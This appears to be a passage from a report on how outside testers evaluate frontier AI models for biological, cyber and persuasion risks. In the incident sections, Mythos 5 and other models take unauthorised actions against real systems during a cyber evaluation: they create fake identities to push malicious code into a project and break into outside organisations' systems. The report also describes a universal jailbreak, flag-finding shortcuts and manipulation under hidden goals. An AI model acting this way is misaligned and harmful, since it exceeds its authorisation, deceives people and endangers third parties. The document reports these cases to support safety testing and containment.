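The main trials seem to contradict each other, but they tested different people on different tasks.

| Study | Participants | Models | Control group | Task | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PhD biologists | Mythos Preview, helpful-only | Internet only | Writing a virology protocol | Fewer critical errors, but no complete protocol |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Models with safeguards | Internet only | Questions and computer tasks | Better than the control group and experts |
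| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Mid-2025 models without safety filters | Internet only, including videos | Laboratory work | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |

The type of task probably explains most of the gap between the two novice studies. The participants' background matters too, because a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

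The result depends on the control group as much as on the model. More than half of Active Site's internet group learned to grow cells without any AI, so the models had less room to make a difference. That group could read forums and watch videos, but the researchers blocked AI summaries in search results. Blocking them was necessary for a clean comparison, but most people no longer search the internet without them.

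No trial has reproduced the situation of a real attacker. Active Site's participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder. They also couldn't study at home, message a friend or hire someone with experience, any of which could have made it easier. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a co-author of the laboratory study, says researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

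### The people and time required

A serious testing programme needs several kinds of expertise. Virologists write questions and judge answers, and biosecurity specialists decide which abilities would matter to an attacker. Laboratory trials also need staff to run the facility and train beginners in safety, and statisticians who understand trial design. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for chemical weapons risk, it relied on just two experts with long experience in defensive work.

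In Active Site's trial, an independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and the staff who assessed samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Two couriers collected the samples under secret participant numbers and mixed the groups together before testing. Without these precautions, staff who expected the models to help might have judged samples from the group with model access more generously.

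GovAI identifies a shortage of skilled people, especially those who can run operations, as a bigger obstacle than money. It recommends starting a new trial about every six months, independent of product launches, because careful long-term studies don't fit release schedules. For example, GPT-5 came out during Active Site's trial, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. SecureBio, by contrast, had one week to test GPT-5.5 before release. Three of its scientists did about 22 hours of probing, which was enough to assess the model's knowledge but not to observe people using it.

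GovAI also wants researchers to start piloting trials of expert uplift now. These will be harder to run because experts are scarce and differ widely in skill, and some can already do much of the task without help. A small trial could therefore easily miss a real effect.

### Information hazards and classified knowledge

An information hazard is accurate information that could help someone cause harm, such as a realistic test question or a model's correct answer to it. Testers reduce such hazards partly by using harmless substitutes, as Active Site did with its virus. But someone then has to argue that the substitute resembles the dangerous task closely enough. One of OpenAI's tests for the expert threshold uses viruses that infect only bacteria, and the company acknowledges that the test is not directly relevant to a threat.

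Another solution is to keep the tests secret. OpenAI has never published the tacit knowledge questions it wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous pathogens, and SecureBio keeps its human pathogen test private. This also keeps the questions out of models' training data, but other scientists can't check the answer key or judge the quality of the questions. The bounties for biological safeguards also require non-disclosure agreements.

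Active Site had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publishing the trial, and the board approved publication. The paper includes the design, the success rates and a detailed account of what went wrong, which allowed Rodriguez and colleagues to challenge its explanation. Independent review seems better than leaving the decision to a developer, although two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board.

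Nuclear risks have to be tested separately, with the government. Much of the relevant weapons design information is classified in the United States, so a private group could not lawfully write and circulate a realistic set of questions. Since 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic to test Claude models for nuclear risks. The questions and detailed results are not public, so outside scientists can't examine them even in the limited way they can examine the VCT.

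## How do outside experts test for cyber risk?

Cyber testers can often let a model attempt the harmful task itself, because a simulated computer network behaves much like a real one, whereas biology testers have to rely on harmless stand-ins, written plans and expert opinion. Cyber tests are also far quicker to score. But a model that can attack a simulated network may also be able to attack real ones, and in 2026 some models attacked real networks during tests.

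### What the tests involve

The simplest test is an isolated challenge, often called "capture the flag". Testers hide a piece of data (the flag) in a system with a weakness, which the model must find and use to get the flag. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The same model scored about four points lower in AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5, so a small gap between two models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

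An isolated challenge tests one skill at a time. A real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to carry out the full sequence. Experts test the whole sequence with cyber ranges, which are networks built with weaknesses that an attacker has to exploit one after another. UK AISI starts the model at the point where an attacker has just gained access. Testers can count the steps a model completes even if it never finishes the attack.

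In a search for unknown flaws, the model looks for a way into real software or hardware, and the testers may not know whether one exists. This is closer to what a skilled attacker does. It is also the hardest kind of test to prepare for, because any flaw the model finds could affect real users until the maker fixes it.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for all three kinds of test. Astra solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once. It succeeded in 59% of attempts at longer attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On real systems, its success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 14% and 17% at each level. Astra's higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that Irregular's difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model.

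Safeguard tests, by contrast, show how much help with an attack a criminal with an ordinary account could get.

### Why cyber results are easier to check

In a capture-the-flag challenge or a cyber range, a computer can check whether the model produced the right flag, so nobody has to judge how convincing its answer sounds. Testers can therefore repeat a challenge many times with little more than computing power, whereas Active Site's laboratory trial took eight weeks.

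Quick feedback also helps the model. When an attack fails, it is usually clear at once and the model can try something else, whereas someone growing cells may wait days to learn that a step went wrong. OpenAI points out that extra computing power can make a particularly large difference where success is easy to verify, as it is in many cyber tasks.

An automatic check can still mislead, because it confirms only that the model has the flag, and the model may have found it in a file that the testers left exposed. GPT-5.6 Sol took shortcuts like this in METR's software tests. Testers therefore also need to read some of the transcripts.

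Other cyber results need more human judgement. A program can often confirm that an attack on real software works, but a specialist has to determine whether the flaw is new and how serious it is. In safeguard tests, someone has to decide whether an answer would help an attacker, which is difficult because network defenders ask many of the same questions.

### The first completed range

In The Last Ones, a UK AISI test, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, became the first model to complete it. According to AISI, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

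The range was an easy target in some ways. It had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools a company might use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but the institute couldn't tell how the model would do against a well-defended one.

Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the institute's industrial control range. It got stuck on the ordinary office computing part, so the result shows little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

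GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved, because no earlier model had done it.

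### The effect of a bigger budget

All these results depend on how long the testers let the model work. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens had already considerably improved earlier models' results, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. An attacker who let it work longer could therefore probably exceed its success rate of 3 in 10.

A model can get stuck at many points in a long attack, and a larger budget lets it try another approach. If it fails on a small budget, testers can't easily tell whether it lacked the skill or ran out of time.

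The evidence is thinner for the largest token budgets. For three older models, UK AISI ran 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. The general trend is still fairly convincing because it appears across several models, but the size of the gain for any one model is uncertain.

### The hardest range

By December 2026, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's newest models on Zero Energy, a much better defended network. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, the network had no weak path deliberately built in, so nobody knew in advance how a model might get through.

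GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Half of them took no more than 15.4 hours, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs.

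| Range | Model | Successful attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* |
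| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Constantin |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Constantin |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Constantin |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on this particular network twelve times in a row, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below about 78%. UK AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools for the first time in its ranges. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

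AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The testers turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures the models' ability rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them. The network had no active defenders, who in a real company might have had many hours to notice the attack. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. An attacker could sometimes get extra access in other ways, such as stealing a password, but it is uncertain how the models would have done from the planned starting point.

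The result matters for OpenAI's "Critical" rating in cybersecurity, which a model can reach by meeting either of two criteria. It must either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Zero Energy is mainly evidence about the second test, while Irregular's work on real systems is relevant to the first. UK AISI thought its results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. That judgment seems right, although a network that no one is monitoring is only partly defended.

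### The cost of a successful attack

A low success rate can understate the risk because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. OpenAI therefore suggests that testers also consider the expected cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate.

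Suppose one attempt with a cheap model costs $50 and works 10% of the time. An attacker would need ten attempts on average, so each success would cost $500. A better model costs $600 per attempt and works 80% of the time, which comes to $750 per success. The better model is far more reliable, but a patient attacker would get more successes for the same money from the cheap one.

On Zero Energy, every completed run by the two Astra models succeeded, so a success cost about the same as an attempt. Constantin gives a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, though a few expensive runs could make the averages higher. There is no comparable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no successes.

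The calculation assumes that a failed attempt costs only the computing power it uses. That is true on a test range, but on a real network a failed attempt could alert the defenders, who might then fix the weakness. The model's developer might also close the attacker's account. Expected cost is therefore most informative about attackers who have many similar targets, or who can practise on their own copy of the software before attacking.

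### Getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards

UK AISI also tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using these abilities. Its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used tools over many steps. The testers built a custom harness to apply the jailbreak throughout a task. A jailbreak that works throughout a task is more serious than one that produces a single forbidden answer, because an attacker usually needs help from start to finish.

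OpenAI concluded that a test of whether safeguards would stop an expert should include any software the expert might write. But the testers' budget should be realistic, since unlimited resources might make a remote danger look likely.

OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards on its later models, training GPT-6 Astra to resist jailbreaks more reliably before its release. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also made Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers high-risk. OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, presumably including the one UK AISI found.

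This is a large improvement, but an average refusal rate can hide the most important failure, a single method that works on every request. An attacker who finds one doesn't need any other method to work. The universal jailbreak reported for GPT-5.6 Sol in July showed that fixing a known jailbreak may not stop the next one. The better evidence that Astra resists jailbreaks is that the four outside organisations OpenAI hired failed to find a serious one before its release.

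### When a test reached real people

In late July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an older one. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

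In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The model also sent messages and files to real people, and in one run it left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Agents in later runs found and used material it had left behind.

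UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute found no evidence of harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human caution had prevented harm.

UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to let them download tools, so they had not broken out of a closed system. The access had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and the institute had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

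A mistake in the task instructions partly explains this behavior. In some runs, it made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. But Mythos 5 sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that the institute had also never told the models what they were forbidden to do online.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (about 3%). A tester who ran either model once or twice might easily have seen no unauthorised action.

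In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without real targets to examine whether Mythos 5 thought the people were part of the simulation, which might excuse its behaviour. The model often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

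This considerably weakens the excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. When planning containment, testers can't rely on a model to recognise where the exercise ends.

### Hugging Face and other intrusions

During OpenAI's internal tests, models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI has said that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved. The intrusion happened well before most outside testers would receive a model, which is part of Apollo Research's argument for embedded assessments.

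*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four more cases, found in Anthropic's records, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cyber evaluation. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

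These incidents were hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in July. It then discovered it had missed some transcripts, and in August it found a fourth case, which dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, so the search depended partly on the judgement of the same family of models.

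Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new models were. This seems unlikely for the July incident, since a government institute discovered it and had to admit to its own failures. The incidents have also led to European Union inquiries, which a developer would not normally want.

### Isolation

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. By 1 October it had resumed most of them with three changes. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed the design of its tests and the systems they run on. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took place the following month.

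The restriction on internet access is probably the most important change. Testers used to allow access by default, but now they have to justify it. If a model needs outside tools, they can supply these in advance or permit connections only to approved addresses. The restriction makes tests less realistic, because real attackers can use the whole internet, so a good score is more informative than a poor one. AISI is trying to limit the loss of realism by building finer controls into the ranges.

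Live monitoring gives testers a second chance to stop the model if a restriction fails. UK AISI wants its monitors to be able to block an action outside the test, not just record it. In July, even an hour's delay would have mattered much more if the maintainer had accepted the malicious code.

Testers also need to check that the task works. Faulty instructions contributed to the July incident, a misconfiguration caused Anthropic's four incidents, and another setup error affected Zero Energy, with no reported harm. These errors happened at well-funded organisations, so smaller testers should expect to make them too. A trial run with a weaker model could reveal some of them before a dangerous model has access.

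Clear instructions help, but they can't replace containment. In UK AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, a more explicit ban on internet use nearly eliminated the attacks, but even a few would be too many if they affected real people. AISI now argues that containment should hold even if a model tests its limits.

OpenAI has also tightened its own controls. For Astra, it monitored every run in full, including the model's reasoning, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. These measures protect outsiders from tests run at the company, but testers who run the model elsewhere need equivalent safeguards there. The Australian government has published guidance for such testers, *Securing AI testing environments*.

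### Legal permission

Isolation also makes it easier to stay within the law. Computer-misuse laws generally prohibit accessing a system without permission. A developer can let testers attack its model, and the owner of a cyber range can let the model attack the range, but neither can give permission on behalf of GitHub, the software platform that Mythos 5 used in July. GitHub confirmed that some of the model's actions broke its terms of service.

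A tester needs permission from the owner of every system the model is supposed to touch, and must block the model from reaching any others. A safe harbour from the model's developer would not cover an attack on somebody else's server. Both requirements are easy to meet on a cyber range, because the tester usually owns the whole network. The safest way to search for unknown flaws is to install a copy of the software on the tester's own machines, check that the licence allows such research, and report anything serious to the maker.

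Responsibility is less clear when a model exceeds its instructions and the tester did not intend an attack. UK AISI could reasonably say in July that it had not expected models to behave this way. Anyone who now runs a similar test with open internet access and no live monitoring would find it much harder to make that claim.

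## How is persuasion tested, and why is it handled differently?

Persuasion is harder to test than hacking, where a tester can usually point to the flag that a model captured in an exercise. Persuasion testers have to find out whether people changed their minds, which takes volunteers and a control group. They also need some agreement on which kinds of influence are harmful, but developers disagree about this, and OpenAI has changed its position.

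### Argument, manipulation and influence operations

Persuasion by argument gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for instance by deceiving them, playing on guilt or inventing a deadline. Simon notes that people often confuse the two (2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*). Google DeepMind researchers consider manipulation harmful even when it fails, because it undermines a person's ability to reason (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*).

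An influence operation is an organised campaign to shift opinion, usually run by people who hide their identities. It may use honest arguments, manipulation or both, and much of its power comes from how many people it reaches. A test of one model talking to one person therefore reveals little about what a network of fake accounts could do.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't treat honest argument as a catastrophic risk in itself. Google has a danger threshold for manipulation. OpenAI covers manipulation and influence operations in its Frontier Governance Framework but not in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has historically set no threshold for honest argument, manipulation or influence operations.

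### In and out of the safety frameworks

Persuasion was one of four categories that OpenAI tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Each category had four levels, from "low" to "critical". A model would rate "critical" for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated no higher than "medium" with its safeguards in place.

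In the GPT-4o system card of August 2024, persuasion was the only category that OpenAI rated medium risk. OpenAI rated the model's voice low, but its text narrowly crossed the threshold for medium. Overall, the model's political articles and chats were no more persuasive than articles by professional writers, though they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned these risks to the company's published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

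In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" and wanted persuasion restored, at least as a research category. Mowshowitz accepted that society also has to respond to persuasive AI, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

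OpenAI has a reasonable case that persuasion fits badly in a framework for risks that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. But it gave up a commitment to measure models' persuasive ability before each major release, just as evidence of that ability was growing. Making persuasion a research category would have kept the measurements going without blocking any launches.

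The subject came back through European regulation. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation here covers models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for all four.

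Google moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm. Google still labels the level exploratory and may change it considerably. It recommends only moderate security for such a model, arguing that the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself.

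Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but thought persuasion was not yet understood well enough to make commitments about it. But Anthropic has since signed the EU code, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation.

Most other frameworks still focus on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though several developers added sections on manipulation in 2025. One exception is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which lists persuasion and manipulation as one of seven frontier risks and reports that recent reasoning models are much better at it than earlier ones.

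### Three ways to test

The simplest test compares a model with human writers. Researchers measure how much an article or short argument changes the views of readers, who may not know who wrote it. This test is cheap to run, but it leaves out conversation, where models are most persuasive.

In a simulated conversation, one model tries to change the mind of a second model playing a person. Testers can run thousands of these conversations without recruiting anyone and count how often the persuading model lies or applies pressure, but they can't learn whether a real person would have been convinced. The persuading model also seems to behave differently with simulated people. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulation in simulated conversations than in those with real participants.

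The most informative method is a randomised experiment. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, often from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to a chat with a model that argues for the statement and the rest to a chat about a harmless topic. Everyone rates the statement again. If the first group now averages 60 and the second 51, the persuasive effect is nine points. Without the second group, researchers might mistake ordinary changes in people's answers for persuasion.

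### What makes a model persuasive

The largest such project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. It tested 19 language models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

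The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had feared. Ten times more computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry about AI propaganda, added less than half a point on average.

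Telling models to offer plenty of information made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, and it worked better than psychological techniques such as storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. But the models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. The team checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but when the best version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%.

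The falsehoods may have been a by-product of producing as many facts as possible, since a model could run out of good ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

The team trained another model to predict which reply would be most convincing, then used it to choose among the replies of a small downloadable model, Llama 3.1 8B. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A tester who tries only the standard version of an open model could therefore underestimate how persuasive a propagandist could make it. Safeguards on the leading commercial models would not help much, because the propagandist wouldn't need those models.

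### Models against expert persuaders

Campaigns already have human persuaders, so the next step was to compare AI with very good ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers, several of them from UK AISI, offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

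| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Another eight hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
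| AI limited to human speed and message length | None | About 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | None | 13.9 |

No individual human was reliably better than the AI. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write short messages and wait about 90 seconds between them. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. The researchers concluded that its advantage came mostly from the volume of information.

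Participants were bad at spotting false information. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. After a chat about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a company that had spent seven years fundraising for the same charity increased donations by about 7 pence on average.

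These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The donation effect had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

Other 2026 studies compare models with political advertising and examine whether safeguards can prevent misuse. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that frontier models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with large differences between models. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it, and models were persuasive in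 both roles.

Costello and colleagues left the models' standard safeguards on but gave them permission to lie, so the experiment was partly a test of those safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the damage. The results suggest that developers can limit manipulation without making their models useless at explaining things.

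### Google's manipulation tests

Most of these experiments measured whether people changed their minds, not whether the model manipulated them. Google DeepMind tried to separate the two in tests of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal related to public policy, personal finance or health. They told one version of the model to use particular manipulative techniques. They gave another version the same goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that presented one side more favourably.

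In the finance test, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They then talked to a model that secretly favoured one of the funds, and divided the money again. Finally, they could keep a small bonus or stake some of it on their choice, which showed whether they believed in that choice enough to risk money.

The researchers used another model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false promises. The tested model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when only given a goal. The second figure is more worrying for a developer, because a customer could give a model a sales target without intending any manipulation.

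But more manipulation often didn't produce more persuasion. In most comparisons, the two versions had similar effects on what people believed and did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used appeals to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where it did worse than the cards in one comparison. Results also differed significantly between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested the model only on American voters could therefore easily misjudge its effect on Indian patients.

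Google DeepMind (2026) says it uses this work to help track its manipulation threshold. The study is a good start, and Google discloses its methods unusually openly. But Google tested its own model, and the tests leave out most influence operations because they don't cover a model that writes propaganda for someone else to distribute.

### What happens outside the experiment

Participants in all of these experiments are certain to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens without that certainty in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting comfortable with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government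 to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

The eight-week hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread). When it ended, another group had one openly persuasive chat on the same subject, which moved opinion by 0.36, about ten times as much. In terms of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the chat won over about 21 people in every 100 and the campaign about one, a result too small to distinguish from zero.

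The main obstacle was finding a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Even those who did changed their views much less than people who had the open chat, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a full discussion.

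Some participants noticed something was wrong. They were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed its opinions harder might persuade more people, but it could also lose customers.

This is the best evidence so far that the earlier experiments overstate what a chatbot can do in ordinary use. But it covers only one issue and a deliberately restrained approach, and participants knew they were in a study. It is also weak evidence about people who ask a chatbot for political advice themselves. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that, in late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Even 0.01% would amount to 10,000 requests in every 100 million conversations.

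In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Republicans did worse in key races than polls had predicted. Some campaigns also tried AI text conversations, a medium that should suit language models, but in one campaign only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied.

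The election result is weak evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and advertisements lack the back-and-forth that makes AI persuasive. The low response rate is stronger evidence, because an AI can't persuade people who ignore it. Tadepalli also points out that the five influence operations in OpenAI's first public report on the subject gained almost no real audience. But researchers can study only the operations that someone caught, and successful ones might be harder to catch.

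### Why a threshold is hard to set

A threshold for persuasion is hard to set because test scores don't translate easily into harm. Suppose one model changes the minds of 20% of the people who have a long conversation with it, but only one voter in 1,000 has one. It changes the minds of 0.02% of voters. A much weaker model changes the minds of only 1% of the people it talks to, but it talks to half of all voters, so it changes the minds of 0.5% of them, or 25 times as many. A test of persuasive ability would rank the first model higher, even though the second has the larger effect.

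A very small average effect could matter in a close election, while a large effect on people's views of a minor policy may do no harm. Google's definition leaves open how much change in belief counts as "substantial". Comparing models with human experts doesn't settle the question either, because UK AISI's researchers have already found models that beat champion debaters, and no catastrophe has obviously followed. If OpenAI had kept its persuasion category, it would have had to decide whether results like these made its models too persuasive to release.

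Ethics also limits what researchers can test. They can't try to ruin someone financially to see whether a model can do it, so Google used invented funds, food supplements and charities, and explained the deception to participants afterwards. Researchers can study real elections, and Tadepalli describes one study that covered American, Canadian and Polish votes. But the cases that worry people most are secret attempts to swing an election and models exploiting people in a mental health crisis, and no ethics board should let researchers test either.

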